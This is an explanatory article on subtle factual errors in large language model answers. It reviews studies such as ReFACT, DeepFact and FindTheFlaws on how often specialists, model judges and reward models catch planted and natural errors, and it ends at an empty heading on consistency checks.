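# Detecting subtle factual errors in AI answers that only specialists can check

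## What is a subtle factual error, and who can check it?

A subtle factual error is a small false statement that fits the topic and style of an otherwise sound answer and looks plausible to a non-specialist. For example, the answer may name the wrong gene, give the wrong percentage, or omit that a result was found in mice. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can make such errors even when they answer a specialist question fluently and get nearly everything else right. These errors matter because students, researchers and the general public now ask these models scientific questions, and many of them cannot judge the answers.

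A user of r/AskScience, a moderated science forum on Reddit, asked about the science of immortality. A well-rated answer explained that as cells replicate, there is a very small chance that "your DNA" gets copied incorrectly, and concluded that living forever would require a cure for cancer. In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) created a subtle factual error by having a language model change "your DNA" to "your RNA". They collected 1,001 such pairs of true and corrupted answers, and human annotators kept a corrupted version only if it was coherent, relevant and false. An error that someone inserts on purpose into a correct text, so that its place and nature are known, is a planted error. A natural error is one that a model makes without being asked to.

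The altered sentence contains no clue to the swap, so a lay reader would need to know already that a dividing cell copies its DNA and passes it on, while RNA is mostly a short-lived working copy. A biologist knows this, but the error is harder to spot because cells do make mistakes when they produce RNA, which makes the altered sentence close to a true one. It fails as a step in the argument because a faulty RNA molecule soon breaks down, whereas a fault in DNA passes to every descendant cell and can lead to cancer. A model's training text almost certainly contained all these facts. To work as a checker (any automatic system that labels an answer or claim as correct or wrong), the model must still apply them to one word, in a passage about cells where "RNA" is an expected word.

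### Hallucination, factuality and faithfulness

A model's false statements are commonly called hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes them as "plausible yet incorrect statements" that models produce when they guess instead of admitting uncertainty. In its broad sense, the word covers any false or unsupported content that a model states as fact, from an invented book to a wrong decimal.

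That definition implicitly combines two standards, factuality (agreement with the world) and faithfulness (agreement with a given source). An answer can meet one standard without meeting the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the text supplied to a model gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the text.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to bring both standards under one scheme. An evaluator picks a reference world *W*, which may be a document, a database or the real world, and a policy *P* for deciding which source to follow when sources conflict. Each claim *c* (a single statement that can be true or false) in the reply to an input *x* then gets a value *T*(*x*, *c*) of true, false or unknown, relative to *W* and *P*. The reply is a hallucination if at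 least one claim is false. For example, if a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, the reply is a hallucination relative to the passage but not relative to the real world. The scheme also distinguishes "X is true" from "X is likely true", which matters for subtle errors because dropping "likely" changes the claim.

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) distinguish hallucination from factual error, reserving "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the model's input or its training data. By their definition, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is factually wrong but not hallucinating if it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host after the Paris games have taken place. They separate the two because a model can avoid hallucination by declining to answer when unsure, without gaining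 any knowledge. The distinction matters little to a reader who has been given the wrong city. Subtle factual errors are failures of factuality, whatever their origin. Many experiments nonetheless measure faithfulness, or agreement with a given document, because the document provides a clear standard to check against. Faithfulness and factuality scores should not be treated as interchangeable.

### Kinds of error

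*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) provides the catalogue closest to specialist practice. Two scientists, one in aeroacoustics and one in the non-destructive testing of materials, wrote 68 questions about their own papers. Mixtral-8x7B, a small open model, answered them using passages retrieved from the papers. The research team sorted the errors into a scheme, then tried it with ten more scientists and engineers, who each wrote twelve questions about their own papers. The resulting scheme has 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, failures to combine sources, formatting problems and system failures. Mixtral is far behind current models, so the frequencies of these errors are a poor guide to today's systems. The kinds of error are probably a better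 guide.

Some errors change a single term. *REPAIR* (2026) lists natural errors from a biomedical dataset that a model helped to write. In one, the model wrote BCL1 where the source text had BCL2, a family of proteins that help myeloma cells survive. In another, it swapped CDK4 for CDK6. Other errors add a negation, as when another corruption in *ReFACT* turns the "very small chance" of a copying mistake into "no chance". Wrong numbers may be harder to catch, because general knowledge doesn't help. One answer in the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues put the gap between a simulation and an experiment at up to 16%, but the paper reported differences of 1 to 14%. Even an expert would probably need to check the paper to notice the error.

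Other errors widen a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. One abstract concluded that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg, beat placebo in controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks among youths with type 2 diabetes, without an effect on body mass index. A model's summary called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. The summary dropped several qualifiers (the dose, the duration, the comparison with placebo and the null result) and added a claim about safety. Overgeneralisation is a closely related error. For example, a finding that a vascular procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully" in the patients studied became the statement that it "is a safe and effective treatment option".

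The three models that did this most, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B, broadened conclusions in 26 to 73% of cases in spring 2025. These figures don't measure factual error, because Peters and Chin-Yee counted a shift from past to present tense as a broadening (from coffee "did not result in" extra heartbeats to coffee "does not significantly increase" them) and did not check whether the broader claim was true. Readers also interpret broad claims differently. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models gave scientific conclusions and unquantified generalisations higher ratings than either laypeople or scientists did. A model judge (a language model prompted to assess another model's answer) might therefore accept a sentence that a specialist would reject.

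The remaining kinds of error concern how facts connect. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes errors in the order of cause and effect among its 11 types of hallucination. In chronic kidney disease, for example, low blood calcium drives the parathyroid glands to release more hormone. A hypothetical answer that blames the low calcium on the extra hormone uses the right terms but reverses cause and effect. Merged findings combine details that are each true of some study but not all true of any single study. Mixtral, for example, attached techniques from one paper to the experiments of another.

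One error can also lead to others. When an aeroacoustics expert asked about "BVI noise", the noise from blade vortex interaction on a rotor, the model expanded the letters as "Boundary Value Problem". It then discussed monopole terms, a class of sound source that does not include this noise. The explanation was internally consistent, so a reader looking for contradictions would have found none.

Omissions are a borderline case. When asked how engineers had characterised some microphones, the system correctly named four measurements but left out the calibration settings needed to interpret them. The experts in the study considered this seriously misleading. An omission is a subtle factual error only if it makes the rest of the answer false, as it does with dulaglutide and arguably does not with the microphones.

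### Why a claim is hard to check

The obvious obstacle to checking an answer is a lack of subject knowledge. For *FELM*, an early collection of ChatGPT answers with the errors marked, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) first tried crowd workers, but the labels weren't good enough, so they turned to six expert annotators. Technical skill in AI doesn't replace subject knowledge either. Martin-Boyle and colleagues compared the fault labels that their scientists and their model developer had invented independently. Of the 49 labels, 20 were common to both, 14 were the developer's alone and 15 were the scientists' alone. In an answer about trials of a microphone array, the developer recorded missing detail, while the scientist who knew the project saw that the answer had skipped the main test, which came first, and so had the history wrong.

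A knowledgeable reader may still lack the evidence to check a claim. The answers in *FELM* came without citations, so the annotators had to find supporting or contradicting pages themselves. In the scientists' study, the system reported that the paper did not provide the figures needed to settle one question, but they were in a table on page 8. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* that many papers have no public full text at all. They also give the example of a claim that mindfulness meditation activates the parasympathetic nervous system in 73% of clinical cases, for which there may be no evidence to find. The number is suspiciously exact, but failing to find a source does not make the claim false, so it should be labeled "unknown".

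Specialists also disagree with each other about some claims even when they have the evidence in front of them, as pairs of annotators did on 28% of the claims they judged in a pilot by Abu Ahmad and colleagues. Training helps readers who lack knowledge and a good library helps those who lack evidence, but neither settles a real dispute. In such cases, the answer key (the labels treated as correct when scoring people or checkers) is partly a record of opinion.

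### Detecting, localising, correcting

Detecting an error, localising it and correcting it are different tasks. Detection only requires judging whether an answer, or a claim in it, contains an error. A biologist might feel sure that something in the immortality answer is wrong before seeing what it is. Localisation means pointing to the exact words that are wrong, and correction means supplying the right ones.

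Wang and colleagues score the three separately. For localisation, they divide the number of characters that are both marked and wrong by the number that are marked, wrong or both, and they require at least 0.5. The wrong words "your RNA" are 8 characters long. A checker that marks "that your RNA" scores 8/13, or 0.62, and passes. One that marks "your RNA gets copied" scores 8/20, or 0.4, and fails, although a human reader would find the hint useful.

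To test correction, they show the checker where the error is and require the exact original wording, so "DNA" in place of "your DNA" would count as a miss. They chose this rule because plausible but false replacements scored high on softer measures of similarity. Under this rule, GPT-4o, the best model they tested, restored the right term only 28% of the time. Often, though, an error has more than one valid correction. Xu and colleagues illustrate their own system with a list of pre-trained language models that wrongly includes TF-IDF, a formula for weighting words. The system replaces it with RoBERTa, but T5 would have been equally correct.

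### How to score a checker

Error detection has four standard scores. Suppose a test set holds 100 answers with an error and 100 without. Accuracy is the share of all 200 answers that the checker labels correctly. Precision is the share of flagged answers that contain an error, and recall is the share of answers with an error that the checker flags. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only when both are reasonably high.

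| Checker | Wrong answers flagged (of 100) | Correct answers flagged (of 100) | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 66 | 33 | 0.665 | 0.667 | 0.66 | 0.663 |
| Trigger-happy | 90 | 55 | 0.675 | 0.621 | 0.90 | 0.735 |
| Flags everything | 100 | 100 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.667 |

A checker needs no knowledge to flag every answer in a balanced set. Its precision is then 0.5 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.667. That is slightly higher than the F1 of the even-handed checker, which labelled two thirds of the answers correctly. The trigger-happy checker also has a higher F1 than the even-handed one, mostly because it raises more alarms, since their accuracy is almost the same. These two profiles are close to what Wang and colleagues measured for GPT-4o (even-handed) and Llama-3.3-70B (trigger-happy). An F1 of about 0.67 on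 a balanced set is therefore no evidence of skill unless accuracy or precision is reported with it.

Outside such test sets, the balance of correct and incorrect material is usually different. In *FELM*, 785 of 4,425 answer segments contained an error, about 18%, so flagging every segment would give an F1 of only 0.30. If the trigger-happy checker still caught 90% of the errors and flagged 55% of the correct segments there, about three out of four of its flags would be false alarms.

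## How often do people, including experts, miss these errors?

A mistake in Google's May 2024 paper on Med-Gemini, its AI model for medicine, went uncaught for more than a year. One of the model's sample reports mentioned an "old left basilar ganglia infarct", according to Tangermann in *Doctors Horrified After Google’s Healthcare AI Makes Up a Body Part*. An infarct is tissue that has died for lack of blood. The basilar ganglia don't exist, although the brain does have basal ganglia, which are clusters of nerve cells deep inside it, and a basilar artery, which runs along the brainstem.

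Bryan Moore, a neurologist, noticed the error and told Google. According to InsideHook's *Google’s Medical AI Hallucinated a Nonexistent Part of the Brain*, which summarises Hayden Field's reporting for The Verge, Google then changed the wording in its blog post without announcing the change. It later added a caption saying that "basilar" is a common mis-transcription of "basal", that the model had learned it from its training data, and that the meaning of the report was unchanged. The error remained in the paper.

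Google's explanation is believable, and it suggests why the error lasted. A doctor who knows the basal ganglia probably reads "basilar" as a slip or doesn't notice it at all. The error still matters, because a blockage of the basilar artery is a different and often far more dangerous kind of stroke. One case isn't enough to estimate how often specialists miss such errors, because nobody knows how many of them read that line closely. To measure a rate, researchers have to give reviewers text with known errors.

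### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied this in deep research reports, the long surveys that a model writes after searching the web. The researchers recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each student had at least one first-author, peer-reviewed paper in the area and wrote six research questions about it. Three systems, from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project, each produced two reports, and the student picked the one from each system that they felt most confident about checking.

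The students judged about 40 claims per report, with the sample weighted towards claims that were central to the report or that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. Each claim was a whole sentence, which they rated as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. The whole sentence failed if any part of it was bad.

Roughly a quarter of the claims were known-answer claims, meaning claims of known truth or falsity that the researchers had hidden among the others. To make the false ones, Huang and colleagues took real sentences from the reports and planted errors in them. They modelled the errors on failures that they had seen in a pilot study, which they grouped by the stage of research at which each one arises:

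- Errors of collection include an invented reference or a finding credited to the wrong paper.
- Errors of analysis include reversing cause and effect, or merging separate facts into one misleading claim.
- Errors of generalisation include dropping a qualifier or stretching a result to another field.

This method takes little work because the researchers only have to confirm that their own change made the sentence wrong. For the known-answer claims that were true, they chose narrow statements with a citation, such as a single statistic. A language model and then a person checked that the cited source supported each statement.

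Working alone, the students judged 60.8% of the known-answer claims correctly. They had also reported high confidence in their judgements.

That score is easy to misread because 120 of the 143 known-answer claims in the final test set (84%) were planted errors. If a reviewer gets credit for rejecting a false claim as either "contradicted" or "inconclusive", which is how Huang and colleagues score models, rejecting every claim unread would have scored 84% and accepting every claim would have scored 16%. The students scored between the two, so they must have accepted many false claims.

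The students' score of 60.8% is 87 right answers out of 143. They caught 64 of the 120 planted errors (missing 47%) if they accepted all 23 true claims, and 87 (missing 28%) if they wrongly rejected all 23. The share they missed is probably nearer 47%, because reviewers seldom reject sound material (the clinicians described below accepted 92% of correct answers). So these specialists probably missed close to half of the planted errors, even though they knew that the batch contained hidden tests and their full pay depended on passing them.

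Accepting claims by default is reasonable when most are true, but a reviewer who does so can score well on accuracy and still miss many errors. In the test set, 27% of the claims were unsupported, not counting the planted errors. On that mix, a reviewer who accepted every true claim and caught only 53% of the false ones would be 87% accurate.

The planted errors were probably not debatable. When Huang and colleagues later showed the students how they had made the known-answer claims, the students agreed with 99.3% of the verdicts. The students also reached 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing models' verdicts and evidence, so the claims could be checked.

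The size of the study is a bigger worry. With fifteen reports at three per person, it apparently had about five experts, too few to tell us much about specialists in general. They were also students, although Huang and colleagues chose students deliberately after finding in pilot work that senior researchers were often less attuned to fine detail. Some of the planted errors, such as a wrong citation, misstate the source of a fact that may itself be true.

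### Clinicians judging exam answers

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested clinicians on natural errors. They built five datasets for research on scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. Each dataset contains questions, long worked answers, some correct and some flawed, and experts' descriptions of the flaws.

The medical dataset uses MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions for US medical exams. Recchia and colleagues selected 319 questions so that GPT-4 had answered 80% of them wrongly according to the official answer key. Two clinicians independently assessed each answer. They could search the web and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. The researchers dropped 97 questions on which neither clinician had reached the official answer, leaving 160 flawed answers and 62 correct ones.

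Recchia and colleagues report how one clinician and five models did on the same task with this set. The last column of the table gives the share of flawed answers for which the reviewer described the same error as the expert annotation, as judged by a Claude model.

| Reviewer | Accuracy | Flawed answers recognised | Correct answers accepted | Error correctly described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician | 57.7% | 44.4% | 91.9% | 34.4% |
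| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.0% | 23.8% | 100% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o | 62.0% | 47.8% | 98.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.7% | 56.2% | 93.5% | 36.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3% | 78.8% | 95.2% | 54.4% |
| o3-mini | 84.2% | 78.1% | 100% | 66.2% |
| Rejecting everything | 72.1% | 100% | 0% | n/a |

The clinician's results resemble the students'. The clinician accepted nearly all of the correct answers and more than half of the flawed ones, and did worse overall than someone who rejected every answer would have. When clinicians sensed that an answer was wrong, they often gave a different reason than the annotators did.

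The study's design made the task unusually hard. A strong model of the time had mostly failed the questions, which were far from typical of what patients or doctors ask. Most of the clinicians had trained or practised in Britain, where recommended care sometimes differs from what a US exam expects. When the clinicians chose their own answers, each agreed with the answer key on only 51 to 59% of the questions. Reviewers who would have picked a wrong answer unaided would struggle to see the flaw in an argument for it, so the study partly measures how hard the exam was.

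Dropping the 97 questions may have had the opposite effect. If the answer key was right about them, they were the ones both clinicians got wrong, so removing them inflated the human score. Recchia and colleagues could not tell whether this was the case or whether the key was wrong, which would have made removing them fair.

The 34.4% figure also calls for caution because two careful reviewers can describe the same error differently. On the dataset's graduate-level science questions, a model that saw the correct and flawed solutions side by side agreed with the expert about the first error only 73.8% of the time, so a perfect reviewer might score well below 100% on this measure.

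Four of the five models were more accurate than the clinician, and three were better at describing the error. The models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are much stronger. Some of the tested models' advantage may come from having seen the questions in training, since MedQA has been public for years. But the gap between o3-mini and the clinician is large, so this exposure would need to have had a large effect to explain it.

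### Law, surgery, Lojban and code

Human reviewers did much better elsewhere in *FindTheFlaws*. One dataset covers contract and evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language with few speakers and a formal grammar. For each two-choice question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote one argument for the right answer and one for the wrong one. At least two experts reviewed every sentence, and further experts then judged a sample to give a human baseline. For the programming dataset's baseline, reviewers judged whether a program solved a problem, and then whether a written argument about that program was sound.

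| Material | Human reviewer | Share flawed | Accuracy | Flawed items recognised | Error correctly described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences about surgery | Majority of three clinicians | 23% | 91.1% | 89.7% | 84.6% |
| Sentences about law | One expert | 47% | 89.5% | 81.6% | 58.7% |
| Sentences about Lojban | One expert | 54% | 92.3% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Computer programs | Programmers | 50% | 98.4% | 97.8% | n/a |
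| Arguments about programs | Programmers | 66% | 92.2% | 91.6% | 59.6% |

The law and surgery tasks, on which accuracy was about 90%, were easier than the medical exam task in several ways, so the results do not necessarily conflict. Most importantly, Recchia and colleagues removed every sentence on which the original reviewers had disagreed, about one in five in both subjects. Subtle factual errors are likely to be in sentences that one expert faults and another passes. The surgery figure also pools the judgments of three clinicians, who can make up for each other's mistakes, and accepting every surgery sentence would have scored 77%. In law, nearly half of the remaining sentences were flawed, partly because the models had to argue for wrong answers, so the task was very different from finding one small error in an otherwise sound answer.

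In law and surgery, the models did about as well as the human baselines at telling good sentences from flawed ones. The Claude models were best at describing legal errors, while o3-mini was unusually bad at it, although it had done best on medical exams. In Lojban, the most obscure subject in the set and one few people could check, the expert was much better than every model at both recognising flawed sentences and explaining them. This is probably because models have seen little Lojban text, whereas the reviewers had spoken it for years. One of the two original reviewers had chaired the committee that defines the language.

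Human accuracy was highest for programs, at 98.4%. Programmers can run a program on test cases, which Recchia and colleagues asked the reviewers to supply, but most specialist claims can't be checked in an equivalent way.

The maths and science datasets have no human baseline, but they show that a reviewer can also reject too many correct answers. For the science questions, GPT-4 drafted flawed solutions, and experts made the errors in most of them subtler to try to fool a non-expert who had time to search the web. o3-mini flagged 95.8% of these flawed solutions but also rejected 44.5% of the correct ones, whereas it rejected none of the correct medical answers. How readily a model accepts an answer evidently depends a great deal on the material.

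The test most relevant to subtle factual errors used arguments that reached the right verdict about a program by faulty reasoning. For example, an argument might correctly conclude that a program fails but blame the wrong line. Programmers described the recorded fault in only 26.4% of these arguments, compared with 59.6% in the wider set. The best model, o3-mini, did so in 23.6%. Recchia and colleagues reviewed the common failures and found that both people and models often missed subtle errors in arguments with the right conclusion. They add that the low agreement among programmers may mean some of these faults were a matter of opinion.

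### Why reviewers accept false claims

Readers who cannot check a statement directly tend to judge it by how it is written. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State. The more conversational the chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Liao and Sundar argue that a conversational manner weakens people's usual suspicion that machines lack human intuition. Sundar adds that a reply to a person's exact question seems tailored to them.

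An earlier Purdue University study found something similar with technical material. Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024) reports that 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions contained misinformation, and that people tended to trust the answers because they were polite and well written. Both studies support the idea that readers take fluency as a sign of accuracy, but neither isolates small errors in specialist answers. Fluency could have a stronger effect with such errors because there is less to notice, or a weaker one because specialists can rely on other cues.

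A language model writes equally smooth prose whether or not it has the facts right, so its fluency is a poor guide to its accuracy. Fluency may be a better guide with human authors, if the careless ones make more mistakes. The GPT-4 answers that the clinicians reviewed usually commented on all five options in turn, as a careful doctor might, but four out of five of these answers were wrong.

A second explanation is that readers trust the rest of an answer more when they find parts of it correct. A reader who has confirmed nine sentences has some reason to believe the tenth. In the programming result, reviewers did worse when the conclusion was right, which fits this explanation. But the models' scores fell by about as much as the programmers' did, so the faults in answers with correct conclusions may have been harder to find or more debatable. A proper test would put the same error into a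 good answer and a poor one and compare how many reviewers caught it in each. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Recchia and colleagues did this, so the explanation remains plausible but weakly supported.

Reviewers also lose concentration as they work through a report. Huang and colleagues saw this in pilot work for *DeepFact*, where reviewers concentrated well on the first several claims and then got worse. A report can contain hundreds of claims, and each requires the reviewer to switch to a new piece of evidence. Huang and colleagues give no figures for the decline, but they responded to it by sampling claims instead of asking for a full check, and by building an interface that let reviewers stop and resume.

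The same pilot suggests that expertise is narrower than job titles imply. Huang and colleagues asked a specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs) to check a report on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering. They also asked a retrieval specialist to check a report on reinforcement learning. Outsiders would call both people experts in language models, yet each worked more slowly and made more errors on the other's topic. People who had moved on from a topic could also fall behind its recent literature. These observations come from a small pilot, but they are consistent with the trouble British-trained clinicians had with a US exam.

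Adding a second reviewer may not help much if the subject is slightly outside their field. In the pilot, second reviewers often deferred to the first or made the same superficial judgement. Agreement then rises without any gain in accuracy.

Reviewers may also miss errors because they expect too few, in which case a warning should help. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) tested this with 419 people recruited online, who rated the accuracy of genuine text, text with minor hallucinations and text with major ones. A warning about hallucinations lowered the ratings of both kinds of false text and had no significant effect on those of genuine text. This is the desired result, because a warning that made people doubt everything equally would not help them find errors.

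The clinicians' results are less encouraging. Partway through their study, Recchia and colleagues began telling the clinicians that the model got only 20% of these questions right. One clinician answered every question. After the warning, this clinician's agreement with the model fell from 69.1% to 57.6%, and agreement with the official key rose from 45.6% to 57.6%. The other nine clinicians, who divided the questions among themselves, agreed with the model on 53.7% of questions before the warning and 54.1% after it. The comparison is rough because the two batches contained different questions. Still, doctors who had been told that four in five of the answers were wrong, but not which ones, kept agreeing with more than half of them.

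## Why do automatic checkers that consult no sources miss them?

An automatic checker that looks nothing up has to rely on some signal that usually goes along with truth, and a subtle factual error can leave any such signal almost unchanged. A model judge relies on what it learned in training. Consistency checks look for disagreement between repeated answers, similarity measures compare wording and topic, and activation-based detectors examine the numbers inside a model as it writes.

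### Model judges

The simplest checker is a model judge, which needs only a question, an answer, and an instruction to check whether every part of the answer is correct. To catch a one-word error, the judge has to give that word more weight than all the correct text around it.

*ReFACT*, the source of the DNA and RNA example, tests this directly. Wang and colleagues began with 10,282 well-rated questions from r/AskScience and their best-rated answers, each 500 to 1,000 characters long. Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, listed the facts in an answer and corrupted one by either negating a sentence or swapping a term. For a swap, it chose a phrase that people outside the field would find hard to check, looked for other mentions of the same thing, and proposed false replacements. A separate classifier removed replacements that were only synonyms.

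In a batch of 400, human annotators accepted 58% of the negations and 57% of the swaps. The final set has 527 negations and 474 swaps. When three annotators judged the same 100 samples, they agreed 73% of the time. Wang and colleagues kept only items that had a consensus, which should have removed many doubtful cases, but some of the remaining errors are probably debatable.

They then tested nine models. In one task, the judge saw a single answer and had to decide whether it was entirely correct. In another, it saw the original and the corrupted version side by side and had to pick the correct one. Guessing would score 0.50 on both. The last column of the table shows how often a wrong attempt to locate a swapped term pointed to text unrelated to the error.

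| Model | Single answer | Side by side | Swapped term located | Swapped term corrected | Wrong locations in unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 67% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 59% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 52% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 64% |
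| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.21 | n/a |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.28 | n/a |

GPT-4o judged two thirds of the single answers correctly but chose the right one from a pair only 60% of the time. The lower score on pairs is surprising, because the two versions differ only at the error, which shows where to look. Signal detection theory gives a rough prediction of accuracy on pairs. Suppose a judge gives each answer a noisy score, and the scores of true and false answers differ by *d* on average, in standard deviations of the noise. The judge will get Φ(*d*/2) of single answers right and Φ(*d*/√2) of pairs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 0.67 on single answers implies a *d* of 0.88, which predicts about 0.73 on pairs. Gemma-3-12B scored 0.71 on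 pairs, exactly as its single-answer score predicts, but GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B scored far below their predictions.

Wang and colleagues suggest that judges compare answers superficially or trust coherent prose too much. A preference for the answer in one position, first or second, could also explain the result. When judging pairs, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.73, a recall of 0.59 and an F1 of 0.53. If these are averages over the two positions, they are consistent with GPT-4o picking the same position about seven times out of eight. In that case, the low score would be weak evidence of what GPT-4o knows. Showing it every pair in both orders would settle whether it has such a preference.

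GPT-4o located 47% of the swapped terms and 66% of the negations. Negations were easier to locate because the judge only had to name the sentence, not the exact words. Wang and colleagues also examined 5,826 wrong locations marked by the seven open models. About 61% were in text unrelated to the error, and 91% shared no characters with it. The models often marked technical terms, names or general scientific phrases that stood out but were correct. In the immortality answer, for example, a judge might mark "curing cancer" and overlook "your RNA". Such a judge can reject a corrupted answer for the wrong reason and still get credit on the single-answer task.

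The paper's claim that larger models don't solve the problem is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues point out that the share of wrong locations that were in unrelated text fell only from 67% to 61% between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, but this compares a Gemma model with a Llama model. Within the Gemma family, the share fell from 67% to 52%. The share also doesn't measure how many mistakes a model makes. Accuracy on single answers rose steadily with size in both families, and Gemma's correction score rose from 0 to 0.24. Scale clearly helped within each family, though size is a poor guide when comparing families, since Llama-3.3-70B did worse than Gemma-3-27B on four of the five tasks.

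They also conclude that reasoning cannot make up for knowledge a model lacks. When they added worked examples and a request for step-by-step reasoning, Gemma-3-27B's score fell from 0.71 to 0.64. However, their ordinary prompt already asked for a step-by-step analysis, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of step-by-step reasoning. None of the nine models was a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

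### Do newer models judge better?

Older models were sometimes worst at judging their own answers. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) collected natural errors by GPT-4 and Llama 2. In one task, the models received factual questions, some of which contained a small false detail, and had to identify those with no valid answer. Experts found errors in 62% of GPT-4's responses. When the same version of GPT-4 judged those responses, its F1 was 0.20, which implies that it flagged only about one wrong response in eight or nine. Its F1 on Llama 2's responses was 0.62. Llama 2's higher error rate can't explain the gap, because a judge that flags one error in eight can't reach an F1 above 0.22 at any error rate. GPT-4 probably missed its own errors because it still lacked the knowledge it had needed to answer correctly.

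The published *ReFACT* scores stop at GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, so the evidence on newer judges comes from related tasks. *AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 questions about health, finance and law that each begin with a confident falsehood, such as "As we know, drinking milk protects against prostate cancer." GPT-5 corrected the falsehood 90.2% of the time on average, compared with 69.3% for the small Qwen3-4B. GPT-5 may have had an advantage, because Szelestey and colleagues used it to help write the material and used the smaller GPT-5-mini to grade the responses.

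Correcting a false premise is easier than finding one wrong word in a long answer, because the falsehood is in the opening sentence. Even so, all six models failed to correct some premises, including the statement that glucosamine "is just for joints and has no effect on lifespan". Another false premise concerned the cash-to-revenue ratio, but the question was about debt and equity. A model could answer that question correctly without mentioning the premise, so a failure to correct it doesn't prove that the model would have classified it as true.

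In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026), GPT-5.4 could identify the wrong words to some extent, while models with about 8 billion parameters struggled. Errors that clash with their context seemed easier to find than errors that require outside knowledge to spot. Wrong digits and units were also fairly easy, perhaps because simple rules of thumb catch many of them. The wrong numbers that specialists worry about, such as 16% in place of 14%, may be harder because both values are plausible. *InFi-Check* (2026) reports that GPT-5 still had trouble with fine-grained error types even when it had the source document.

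Newer models also lack knowledge in some specialist fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without web access. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. But in written answers, only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong provision or did not exist. A model that would cite the wrong provision itself is unlikely to detect a wrong citation in another answer.

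Current models would therefore probably score well above 0.67 on *ReFACT*, whose questions come from a popular science forum. Their scores on obscure specialist claims are much harder to predict.

### Reward models

Developers also use automatic judges to train language models. A reward model scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model gives "your DNA" and "your RNA" the same score, training won't favour the correct one. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Raters who overlook a wrong gene name will mark the clearer or fuller answer as better, and the reward model will learn to do the same.

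*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models can detect subtle errors. Earlier tests often compared answers by different models, so a reward model could succeed by recognising the stronger model's style. In *RM-Bench*, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answers. *AdaJudge* (2026) explains that each prompt has three correct and three incorrect answers, and that each set has one concise answer, one detailed answer in plain text and one detailed answer with formatting. In the hard comparisons, the correct answer has the plainer style, so a reward model that prefers length and formatting will choose the wrong one.

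The benchmark was still in use in November 2026, when *RightDiff* (2026) used it to test for "insensitivity to subtle content differences". But only 129 of the benchmark's 1,327 prompts are in the chat category, which is probably the closest to factual answers. The others cover mathematics, code and safety, so a high overall score could hide poor results on specialist facts.

The factuality section of *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes some answers from models told to make subtle errors and others from models that answered normally. Reward models did worse on the natural errors. GPT-4o labeled the answers as accurate or inaccurate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked the labels, and the developers dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two disagreed. An error that both models missed would have stayed in the set with the label "accurate", so the true difficulty may be even greater.

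### Consistency checks

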